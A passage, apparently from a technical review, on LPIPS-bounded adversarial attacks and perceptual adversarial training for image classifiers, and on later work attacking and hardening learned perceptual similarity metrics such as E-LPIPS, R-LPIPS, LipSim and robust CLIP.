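Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (Perceptual PGD) deals with this by approximation. Near the current picture, it treats the network's activations as if they changed in proportion to the pixels. A matrix J describes how much each activation changes when each colour value changes. The attack then looks for the step δ that

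maximises ∇L · δ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size in LPIPS distance. The answer is a multiple of (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L, which favours changes that raise the loss a lot while disturbing the activations little.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, JᵀJ is a 150,528 by 150,528 matrix with nearly 23 billion entries, so inverting it is impractical. The attack instead approximates the answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies JᵀJ by single vectors without writing out the matrix.

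Laidlaw and colleagues tried two ways of moving a picture back into the budget. One slides it in a straight line towards the original until the distance is small enough. The other, based on Newton's method, repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the LPIPS distance fastest:

x′ ← x′ − (d(x, x′) − ε + s) · ∇d / ‖∇d‖²

where s is a small extra push of 0.01. This usually takes two or three steps. Which method gives the stronger attack depends on the network that measures the distance. When AlexNet measured it, Perceptual PGD left one of their trained ImageNet-100 classifiers with 45.2% accuracy using the straight-line method and 28.7% using Newton's. When the classifier itself measured it, the straight-line method did slightly better, leaving 43.3% compared with 49.7%.

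Their other attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, postpones the problem by allowing the picture to leave the budget at a price. It maximises

L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L is the model's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one. The penalty is zero inside the budget and grows steadily outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs five searches, multiplying λ by ten after any search that ends outside the budget. If the final picture is still outside, it uses the projection described above.

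### Training within the budget

Perceptual adversarial training solves the same min-max problem as Mądry and colleagues' method, but the allowed set contains every picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. The full Lagrangian attack is too slow to run on every training picture, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version that runs a single ten-step search, raises λ from 1 to 10 during it, and omits the projection. Some of the resulting pictures exceed the distance limit, which is tolerable in training, though it would be unacceptable in a test.

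The network that supplies the activations for LPIPS can be the classifier being trained or a separate one. In the self-bounded version, the classifier also measures the distance, so the allowed set changes as it learns. In the externally bounded version, a separate AlexNet, trained beforehand, measures the distance throughout. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even an untrained network's LPIPS distances matched human judgements of adversarial examples better than L2 distance did, which suggests that the self-bounded version's distances can be useful even at the start of training.

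They also attacked only the training pictures that the classifier already labelled correctly. For the self-bounded version on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 74.5% to 82.4% but reduced the share of pictures still classified correctly under every test attack from 26.8% to 21.9%. Training took about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10, and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class.

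### Do the distances match what people see?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with online participants, using adversarial pictures from seven attacks, each with a small, medium and large budget. Participants saw the original and altered pictures in random order for one second each, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and said whether the two pictures were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs.

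The table shows how often people answered "different". The L∞ budgets were 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and the budgets for the two perceptual attacks were 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The JPEG attack alters the values stored in a compressed JPEG file rather than altering the pixels directly.

| Attack | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
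| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv (smooth bending) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv (colour changes) | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 14% | 27% | 45% |

People also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, which gives a rough rate of false alarms.

For each attack and budget, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was strongest with AlexNet, at 0.94. On average, attacks that produced larger LPIPS distances were easier to see, even though they changed the pictures in very different ways.

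An LPIPS budget doesn't determine how visible a change will be. With the same budget of 0.5, people noticed the Lagrangian attack's changes three times as often as Perceptual PGD's. This may be partly because one attack uses more of its budget. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the Lagrangian attack's changes as imperceptible, but people noticed them 27% of the time, more than six times the false-alarm rate, even though they saw the pictures only briefly and one after the other.

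### How Sen and colleagues reached a different result

Sen and colleagues found that the distance between a network's internal features poorly predicted the point at which people noticed a change. The correlation of 0.94 from the other experiment need not contradict this, because the two experiments measured different things.

Sen and colleagues used only the features from a network's last hidden layer, which an attack can disturb greatly without visibly changing the image. LPIPS also includes early layers, which respond to edges and colours, and normalises the activations so that a few very strong responses can't dominate.

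The experiments also differed in what they tested. Sen and colleagues tested whether one picture had the same threshold for different kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged results over about 130 pairs for each of 21 combinations of attack and budget. Averaging removes most of the variation between pictures. Deliberately including both weak and strong attacks also makes a high correlation easier to reach, as it did for L2 distance in Fezza and colleagues' study.

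LPIPS could therefore rank attacks well on average and still be badly wrong about a particular picture. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest this, since LPIPS agreed with individual choices only about six percentage points more often than L2 did. Sen and colleagues' test is more relevant to a fixed budget because an attacker needs to succeed on individual pictures.

### Gains against other attacks

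Perceptual training was meant to protect a classifier against many kinds of change without training on each one. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with five attacks not used in that training, at the medium budgets from the participant study. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100. A picture counts in the last column only if the classifier withstood all five attacks on it.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five |
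|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 |

The self-bounded classifier withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of the pictures, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L∞ training. Most of the gain over L2 training came from bending and colour changes. The AlexNet version did about as well as L2 training, or better, in every column.

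Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by measuring the images these attacks produced. The images' Lp distances varied widely between attacks, so an Lp budget large enough to cover them all would be too large to train with. Their LPIPS distances were much closer together, and a moderate LPIPS budget could cover most of them.

The classifiers were also more robust to changes not designed to fool them, such as random noise, blur and artificial snow. On a standard measure of how much these changes raise a classifier's errors, the self-bounded ImageNet-100 version scored 0.37, compared with 0.41 for L2 training and 0.55 for ordinary training (lower is better).

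### Costs and sensitivity to the budget

The downsides were greater on CIFAR-10. The next table uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 1. "Worst of four" means training on whichever of the four attacks gave the highest loss for each picture.

| Training | No attack | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 4.0 |
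| Worst of four | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 21.9 |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

The AlexNet version was the most robust against the four attacks together, but it was 15 points less accurate than the L∞-trained classifier on clean images and 20 points less accurate under an L∞ attack. The self-bounded version lost much less clean accuracy. It matched the classifier trained on all four attacks, although it had trained on none of them and took a quarter of the time.

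The AlexNet version's advantage here came largely from a training budget that was larger relative to the test attacks. Its budget was 1, and the attacks had an average AlexNet distance of 1.13, which is 13% over budget. The self-bounded version had a budget of 0.5, and the same attacks had an average distance of 0.88 by its own measure, which is 76% over budget. When Laidlaw and colleagues cut the AlexNet budget to 0.7, the share of pictures that withstood all four attacks fell from 27.8% to 16.7%.

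The self-bounded version was even more sensitive. Lowering its budget from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced that share from 21.9% to 4.9%. Adding the missing projection step to the training attack, so that no training picture exceeded 0.5, reduced it to 5.8%. Much of the protection on CIFAR-10 therefore came from training pictures that exceeded the stated budget. A developer who adopts the method has to tune the budget carefully, and the right value depends on which network measures the distance.

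On CIFAR-10, perceptual training with AlexNet protected better against StAdv than training on StAdv itself, with accuracy of 64.5% compared with 53.9%. This is partly because perceptual training used larger changes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained on StAdv with twice the usual budget, accuracy against StAdv at the usual budget rose to 76.1%.

### Little protection inside its own budget

Perceptual training is much less effective against attacks designed for the same threat model. With an AlexNet budget of 0.5, the Lagrangian attack reduced every classifier to at most 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. A perceptually trained classifier had the highest accuracy on each dataset, but manifold regularisation, a defence without adversarial training, came close on CIFAR-10 with 9.1%.

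One likely reason is that an LPIPS budget lets an attacker combine different kinds of change. StAdv can only bend a picture and ReColorAdv can only recolour it, whereas an LPIPS attack can do a little of both and add noise. The fast attack used in training also takes only ten steps, so training may rarely include the most harmful combinations.

In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) attacked the AlexNet-bounded ImageNet-100 classifier with PWCF, a method that uses a general-purpose solver for constrained problems and doesn't need a projection formula. At each step, the solver balances raising the loss against staying within the budget. They capped the loss just above the point at which the classifier makes a mistake, so that the solver wouldn't keep raising the loss outside the budget.

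The table shows how often each attack fooled the classifier while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.5.

| Attack | Success rate | Final pictures outside the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast Lagrangian attack | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Lagrangian Perceptual Attack | 97.0% | 0% |
| PWCF | 100% | 0% |

A better search fools the classifier on every picture, but a researcher who tried only Perceptual PGD would conclude that it withstood attacks on more than 60% of them. Reliable attacks took years to develop for Lp budgets, and they are harder to build when another network computes the distance.

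Liang and colleagues' results also support part of Laidlaw and colleagues' case. Using their own solver together with a strong standard attack, they found that the same classifier had accuracies of 40.9% under L2 changes and 45.2% under L∞ changes, close to the 41.0% and 46.8% that Laidlaw and colleagues had reported. The classifier did resist those two narrower attacks, even though it had no protection against the full range of changes in its own threat model.

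### Tests on a wider range of attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) compared 16 defences on CIFAR-10 using nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so it divided each defence's accuracy by that of a small network trained against the same attack at the same strength. A score of 100 means the defence matched that network's accuracy.

Perceptual training ranked sixth by average score over all 180 attacks. The top classifier, which scored 67.8, was trained on L1, L2 and L∞ changes with extra data. A classifier trained only on L2 changes, with a million extra synthetic pictures, came second with 65.4. It also labelled 91.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 71.6% for perceptual training.

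The extra data may account for much of this. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to perceptual training, its average score reached 69.1. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because they used weaker Lp attacks to save time.

Another ranking used each defence's score on the attack it handled worst. Perceptual training came second with a score of only 3.0, behind the winner's 3.3, and all 16 defences did worse than random guessing. Perceptual training thus offers some of the best protection available against an attacker who can pick any of the 180 attacks, but far too little to rely on.

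Attacks that move pixels were the hardest to resist. The best defence scored 50.4 against StAdv and 38.5 against elastic attacks, which warp the picture. Longer training with an LPIPS budget raised the average score but lowered the worst score, a drop that Dai and colleagues attributed to elastic attacks. An LPIPS budget seems to cover pixel movements only partly, which is consistent with how strictly it limits rotations.

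Attacks can also make changes that people see but disregard. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark for ImageNet classifiers around eight attacks, including falling snow, wood-grain patterns and blocky pixels, and used a human study to check that the pictures kept their meaning. Averaged over the eight attacks, a ResNet-50's accuracy was 1.6% after ordinary training, 10.0% after L∞ training and 13.9% after L2 training. DINOv2, a much larger model without adversarial training, reached about 27%. Perceptual training covers only changes that people can't detect, so it provides no assurance against many of these attacks. DINOv2's result suggests that better general training may help where no perturbation budget applies.

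### Later methods

The defence that narrowly beat perceptual training in the worst-case ranking extends it. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) adds a penalty called variation regularisation. For each training picture, the method searches for two altered versions within the LPIPS budget whose internal features are as far apart as possible, then trains the network to bring those features closer together. The idea is that features that vary little within the budget should also vary less just beyond it. *Position* (2024), a paper arguing for defences that can adapt to new attacks, reports that LPIPS training with this penalty gave state-of-the-art results against unforeseen attacks. It also notes that strengthening the penalty lowers clean accuracy, and that it is poorly understood which new attacks such a defence will resist.

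Attackers can use LPIPS without setting a budget. In *Demiguise Attack*, Wang and colleagues took Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest harmful change and replaced L2 distance with LPIPS:

minimise λ · LPIPS(x, x′) + (a term that reaches zero when the model makes a mistake)

The resulting changes were much larger in pixel terms than those of the original attack and often looked like shifts in lighting or contrast. With SSIM instead, the attack left visible noise along the edges of the picture. The evidence for these differences is a set of sample pictures, which is weaker than ratings from observers.

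LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too, and later work has tried to make the metric itself more robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trains the metric adversarially and then uses it in both of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) builds its metrics on robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. It reports that neither LPIPS nor DreamSim, a newer metric fitted to human similarity judgements, withstands attack. A metric that still agrees with people under attack could set a better budget, but training a classifier with it doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

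Two recent proposals do not use perceptual distance. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) measures a change by how far it moves a picture towards other classes, as estimated from the training data. Under this rule, a small change that starts to turn a dog into a cat can count as larger than a big change in an irrelevant direction. This directly addresses Tramèr and colleagues' objection to a single radius, but the measure is designed to preserve the label rather than to predict what people notice. The paper leaves effective training methods for this threat model to future research.

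*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) argues that perceptual training widens the range of attacks without resolving conflicts between them, since learning to ignore colour changes can make a classifier more sensitive to pixel noise. Its defence trains on known types of attack, uses a picture's spatial frequencies to predict the attack type, and sends the picture through a part of the network specialised for that type. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, the defence kept 13.6% accuracy under an L∞ attack and 37.4% under a colour attack. The paper describes this as the best balance among the methods tested, which did not include perceptual training. The defence also loses the main advantage of perceptual training, that developers don't have to list the attacks in advance.

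LPIPS is still commonly used to report how much an attack has changed a picture. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses it and DISTS, another learned measure, to compare attacks that spread their changes over more or fewer pixels. The paper treats a lower score as evidence of less measured distortion, but states explicitly that it is not evidence that people wouldn't notice the change.

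## Can learned perceptual metrics themselves be fooled?

LPIPS computes its scores from an image classifier's internal activations. Adversarial examples exist because tiny changes to a picture can disturb those activations. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection to feature distances in 2014. Using LPIPS to decide which changes are small is therefore partly circular, because it may share the weakness of the models it is meant to help test.

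### Two kinds of error

Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) say in *E-LPIPS* that a metric that agrees with people should give a large score when two pictures look very different and a small score when they look similar.

A metric can fail by giving a small score to an obvious change or a large score to an invisible one. Sharif and colleagues checked Lp distance for both failures in their tests of sufficiency and necessity. Someone could get a copied picture past a copyright filter by making an invisible change that gets a large score.

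Kettunen and colleagues built an attack for each error and tried both on 30 photographs. The first attack moved each photograph as far as possible towards an unrelated one, while keeping its LPIPS distance from the original no larger than that of a slightly noisy copy. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the altered photographs were about 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy copies were, and the sample pictures look very different from the originals.

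The second attack raised the LPIPS score as high as it could while keeping the L2 distance small. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the score reached 3.1 times the average between two different photographs in the set, so a near-copy scored as much less similar to the original than an unrelated picture would. Kettunen and colleagues used L2 distance in place of human judges here. It is normally a weak substitute, but the result is too extreme for that to matter much.

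LPIPS is much more sensitive to small changes in some directions than in others. For a small change v, the score is roughly vᵀHv/2, where H is a matrix of second derivatives. The measured ratio of H's largest eigenvalue to its smallest was about 112 million. Since the score grows with the square of the change, a change in the least sensitive direction has to be roughly 10,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction to get the same score. An attacker can use the least sensitive direction to make a large change with a low score, or the most sensitive direction to make a tiny change with a high score.

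### Reversing unanimous human choices

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu compared LPIPS with other measures using Zhang and colleagues' human judgements. They kept 12,227 cases in which all five people agreed on which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. They then altered the patch people had chosen until the measure rated the other one closer.

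One attack used projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of about 4/255. Another changed a single pixel and needed only the measure's scores. The table shows how often each attack reversed a choice the measure had originally got right.

| Measure | Gradient attack | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
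| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Before the gradient attack, the AlexNet version of LPIPS matched human judgments in 92% of cases and L2 in 80%. The attack reduced these figures to about 20% and 61%. LPIPS predicts human judgments of ordinary distortions better than L2 does, but L2 is more reliable under attack.

Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye whether the changes were visible, rather than testing this with participants. The changes from their gradient attack are probably hard to see, because Laidlaw and colleagues' participants rarely noticed L∞ changes of 4/255. The one-pixel attack is more likely to be visible, since a bright dot on a patch 64 pixels wide may be easy to spot.

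They also ran the gradient attack in reverse, altering the patch that everyone had judged less similar until LPIPS rated it the more similar one. This worked in 60% of cases.

An attacker may not need access to the measure they want to fool. Ghildyal and Liu used StAdv's smooth bending to make 2,726 patches that fooled the AlexNet version of LPIPS without visible changes. The same patches reversed 4% of L2's correct choices and 6% of the VGG version's. Adding 20 steps of the gradient attack raised these figures to 12% and 43%.

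### Shifts of a pixel or two

A metric can also fail without an attacker. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) first measured how well people notice small shifts in an image. They showed 30 participants pairs of 256-pixel crops side by side and warned them that one might have moved. People called the pictures the same 93% of the time when nothing had moved, 81% after a one-pixel shift, 56% after two pixels and 10% after nine.

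These participants were more sensitive than those in Alabau-Bosque and colleagues' experiment, whose threshold corresponded to about nine pixels on a typical monitor. This may be because they were warned about shifts and could see the edges of the crops. Even so, most people missed a one-pixel shift.

Ghildyal and Liu took Zhang and colleagues' sets of three patches, shifted the two distorted patches sideways by one pixel, and counted how often the shift changed which one each measure scored as closer to the original.

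| Measure | 64-pixel patches | 256-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 12.3% | 3.6% |
| SSIM | 13.1% | 3.2% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| PIM-1 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The shift-tolerant version changes the network's design, mainly by blurring the activations before downsampling them. Michaeli and Soudry later used the same remedy for aliasing in classifiers. PIM, introduced in *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020), instead learns from neighbouring video frames, which often differ by small movements, and uses no human judgements.

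Shifts reduce metrics' accuracy more when the task is to predict whether people would see any difference at all. On Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test, *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* found that a two-pixel shift lowered LPIPS's score by about 7 points without fitted weights and about 3 points with them, while PIM's score fell by less than one point.

Metrics that tolerate shifts can still be fooled. When Ghildyal and Liu warped image patches to fool LPIPS, the same patches also reversed 31% of the correct choices made by the shift-tolerant metric PIM, a far larger share than for L2. On another set of 64-pixel images, their gradient attack reversed 82% of the correct choices made by the shift-tolerant version of LPIPS, about the same as for ordinary LPIPS.

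### Averaging over random transformations

Kettunen and colleagues tried to repair LPIPS by making it look at each pair of pictures many times. Their metric, E-LPIPS, is an average:

E-LPIPS(x, y) = average over T of LPIPS(T(x), T(y))

Each T is a random combination of simple transformations, applied identically to both pictures. It can shift them by up to seven pixels, flip them, swap their red, green and blue values, darken each colour or shrink them by a factor of up to eight. A change designed to mislead the network at one position and scale may have little effect at another. For a precise score, Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations.

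E-LPIPS also changes the network itself. It compares more layers, including the pixels themselves, and randomly switches off 1% of the activations. The original network keeps only the strongest response in each small area, but E-LPIPS uses the average, so an attacker can't alter the weaker responses without affecting the result.

The first attack could now move a picture only 3.0 times as far as the noisy copy, compared with 16 times for LPIPS. Each addition helped:

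| Version of the metric | Distance reached by the attack |
|---|---|
| LPIPS (VGG) | 16.3 |
| With all layers and averaging inside the network | 14.5 |
| With shifts, flips and rotations | 10.8 |
| With colour changes | 6.3 |
| With changes of scale | 4.6 |
| With random switching-off (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

After the repair, the second attack raised the score to 0.63 times the average score between different photographs, down from 3.1 times. The repaired metric's agreement with people was 69.2%, between the figures for the VGG and SqueezeNet versions of LPIPS, so the repair reduced accuracy only slightly.

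This is surprising, because other researchers had broken similar defences for classifiers by attacking the average over the transformations. Kettunen and colleagues used the same strategy against E-LPIPS. They suggest that the strategy worked less well there because an attack on a classifier need only change the final output, while an attack on the metric has to control activations throughout the network. They do not claim a theoretical guarantee.

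E-LPIPS did less well in later tests. Ghildyal and Liu's bent patches reversed 21% of its correct rankings, compared with 6% for the VGG version of LPIPS. In the earlier one-pixel shift test, E-LPIPS's ranking flipped in 8.7% of cases with 64-pixel patches, more often than ordinary LPIPS's did. Its random shifts probably don't help there because they move both pictures together and leave them misaligned.

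### Training the metric against attacks

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the metric instead. It fits the LPIPS weights to Zhang and colleagues' human judgements while an attacker alters one of the two distorted patches:

minimise over the weights [ the maximum over δ of the prediction error when x₀ becomes x₀ + δ ]

where x₀ is a distorted patch and δ stays within an Lp budget. Only the weights change, and the underlying AlexNet stays as it was.

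To show why this was needed, the researchers searched for L∞ changes of up to 0.05 that would maximize the LPIPS score. The score passed 0.5 for nearly every picture in the ImageNet-100 validation set. They took 0.5 from Laidlaw and colleagues' work as the level above which people can see a change. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, but Laidlaw and colleagues' participants often noticed L∞ changes of 8/255, or about 0.03. Many of the changes were therefore probably visible, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of false alarms than it appears.

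R-LPIPS gave the same pictures very small scores, and they stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS. But the 0.5 threshold comes from a version of LPIPS without fitted weights. R-LPIPS has its own weights, so a score of 0.5 may correspond to a different amount of visible change.

Agreement with human choices is a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on each metric's scale. Averaged over six kinds of distortion, an attack of 8/255 on one patch lowered agreement from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. Adversarial training therefore recovered only about a quarter of the lost agreement.

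*R-LPIPS* also used its metric to attack the classifiers that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained to resist attacks within an LPIPS budget. On CIFAR-10, their AlexNet version kept 9.8% accuracy under the Lagrangian attack with an LPIPS budget of 0.5, but only 0.2% when the budget was measured in R-LPIPS. R-LPIPS may allow harmful changes that LPIPS wrongly excludes, or a budget of 0.5 may allow larger changes in R-LPIPS than in LPIPS. The sample pictures don't show which explanation is right.

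### A network that cannot change faster than its input

Random transformations and adversarial training make a metric harder to fool, but a better attack may still succeed. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) sought a guarantee of robustness. They began by attacking DreamSim, which combines the features of three large image models and is then trained on human similarity judgements from the NIGHTS dataset. For each judgement, a person picks which of two pictures is closer to a reference picture.

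Without an attack, DreamSim agreed with people in 96.2% of cases. Agreement fell to 46.3% when the attack changed the reference picture by an L2 distance of 0.5, and to 0.9% at a distance of 2. In a picture 224 pixels wide, an L2 distance of 2 is a typical change of about 1.3/255 in each colour value, which is close to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

LipSim replaces DreamSim's models with a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose output never changes by more than its input. If f(x) is the network's list of features for a picture x, then for every change δ

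‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

Ghazanfari and colleagues achieve this by building every layer so that it can't increase the distance between two inputs. The network then scales each feature vector to a length of 1. This can push two vectors further apart if either was shorter than 1, so the guarantee holds only when both have a length of at least 1 before scaling. LipSim returns no result otherwise, though this never happened on NIGHTS.

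The distance between two pictures is d(x, y) = 1 − f(x) · f(y). If an attacker changes x by δ, the distance changes by

|(f(x + δ) − f(x)) · f(y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂

because f(y) has a length of 1. An attacker who changes a picture by an L2 distance of 0.1 can therefore alter its score by at most 0.1.

The same reasoning shows when a comparison is safe. Suppose x is the reference and LipSim rates x₁ closer than x₀. No change to x can reverse this choice if its L2 size is below

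R = [ d(x, x₀) − d(x, x₁) ] / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖₂

For example, if the two distances are 0.3 and 0.1, and the features of x₀ and x₁ are 0.5 apart, then R is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4.

Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the network to match DreamSim's features on ImageNet. They then tuned it on NIGHTS, with a penalty that pushed the two distances well apart. The version with the strongest guarantees matched human judgments in 82.9% of cases. It was provably right in 66.4% of cases for L2 changes of up to 36/255, and in 23.5% for changes of up to 108/255.

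These guaranteed distances are small. An L2 distance of 108/255, spread evenly over a picture 224 pixels wide, changes each colour value by less than 0.3/255, which would be lost to rounding in an 8-bit file. The proof is more useful for concentrated changes, since it also covers a change of 108/255 to a single colour value. LipSim does better against actual attacks than the proof guarantees. One version agreed with people in 85.6% of cases on unaltered pictures and in 72.2% after an attack with an L2 distance of 2.

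### Metrics built from robust CLIP models

The best results so far come from making the underlying network robust before using it as a metric. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, by Croce and colleagues, starts with CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a list of features. One method, called FARE, trains the encoder to keep its features close to the original ones even on attacked pictures:

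minimise over φ [ the maximum over δ of ‖φ_original(x) − φ(x + δ)‖² ]

where φ is the encoder. Another, TeCoA, trains it to match attacked pictures with the correct ImageNet class names. Both limit δ to an L∞ size of 4/255.

The next table shows percentage agreement with human judgments on NIGHTS under attacks on the reference image. The robust CLIP models in this table were trained with TeCoA.

| Metric | No attack | L∞ of 4/255 | L2 of 3 |
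|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 26.9 |
| LipSim | 85.1 | 32.8 | 53.1 |
| Robust CLIP | 92.3 | 81.9 | 78.5 |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.0 | 87.2 | 84.5 |

Adversarial training raised agreement with human judgements by five points, even before any tuning on those judgements, although it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses features that carry no meaning for people. That explanation fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that changes designed to fool robust networks also affect people.

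The result is less impressive on Zhang and colleagues' patches, where the L∞ attack cut the robust CLIP model's score from 74.1% to 26.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although ordinary CLIP and DreamSim fell to zero. The difference matters because the patches test fine distortions, which makes them a closer test of whether someone would notice a change than NIGHTS, which tests whether pictures are alike in things such as pose, colour and the number of objects.

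Croce and colleagues also tested a content filter that gives each picture the label of the most similar one in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of pornographic pictures, but only 4.2% after an attack of size 8/255 designed to make them resemble safe ones. With CLIP trained by FARE, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after.

### Does this bring back the Lp budget?

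R-LPIPS, LipSim and the robust CLIP models all define robustness by an Lp budget, although researchers turned to learned metrics because Lp distance matched human vision poorly. These choices conflict less than they seem to, because the designers use Lp distance only to require that very small pixel changes have little effect on the score. They rely on the network and the human judgements for larger differences. A small enough Lp budget is safe because people can't see most of the changes inside it.

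Some invisible changes, like small rotations, fall outside such a budget. Rotating a detailed photograph by one degree can easily produce an L2 distance above 2, where LipSim's guarantee is no help because two LipSim scores can never differ by more than 2.

The guarantee also does not prevent LipSim from giving a low score to an obvious change. A metric that scored every pair of pictures zero would satisfy the 1-Lipschitz rule. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem in classifiers. Fitting the metric to human judgements should make such misleadingly low scores less likely, but only for pictures like those that people judged.

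The attacks on LipSim and robust CLIP in the tables stay within an L2 or L∞ limit. An attacker limited only by the learned score can make large pixel changes and search for an obvious one that the metric rates as small. Kettunen and colleagues tested E-LPIPS this way, and this test matters more for setting a budget than accuracy inside an Lp ball does.

### Comparing attacks of different kinds

Even researchers who don't use LPIPS as a limit often use it to compare attacks. In a 2023 test published by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, Bezirganyan asked whether this comparison is reliable when one attack limits L∞ distance and the other limits Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness moves across the picture and how far. Wasserstein distance is another name for the earth mover's distance that Sen and colleagues tested.

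Bezirganyan attacked a VGG classifier, then took the changes made to some pictures and added them to others. These "fake adversaries" had similar-looking noise but rarely fooled the classifier. With an L∞ limit of 0.05, the real attacks succeeded 99% of the time and the fake ones 7%. If LPIPS responded only to what people see, the two groups should have had similar scores.

When LPIPS used VGG, the real adversarial pictures scored clearly higher than the fakes. With AlexNet, the gap shrank from 0.181 to 0.005. But for Wasserstein attacks, the real and fake pictures scored differently even when LPIPS used AlexNet or SqueezeNet. appliedAI's article therefore concludes that LPIPS can't fairly compare Wasserstein attacks with others, and that researchers still need to ask people.

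The evidence that LPIPS can be fooled is stronger for the L∞ attacks than for the Wasserstein ones. The article acknowledges that noise designed for one picture may be easier to see on another. This is especially likely when an attack moves a picture's own brightness around. In the Wasserstein tests, pictures with LPIPS scores below 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those with high scores had very noticeable changes, so LPIPS still reflected some real differences in visibility. At a minimum, researchers should avoid measuring an attack with the same network it was designed to fool.

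Some recent work is more cautious. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports average LPIPS distances of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 at L∞ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, but does not call even the smallest changes imperceptible. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures because any single measure can be wrong or be attacked. Using several measures helps only if they fail on different pictures, and Ghildyal and Liu's results show that they often fail together.

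### Artists who judged the changes themselves

Glaze, a free tool for artists, sets its budget in LPIPS. It alters pictures before artists post them online, so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. *Glaze* (2023) describes how the tool first makes a copy of the artwork in another style, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh. It then searches for a change δ that minimises

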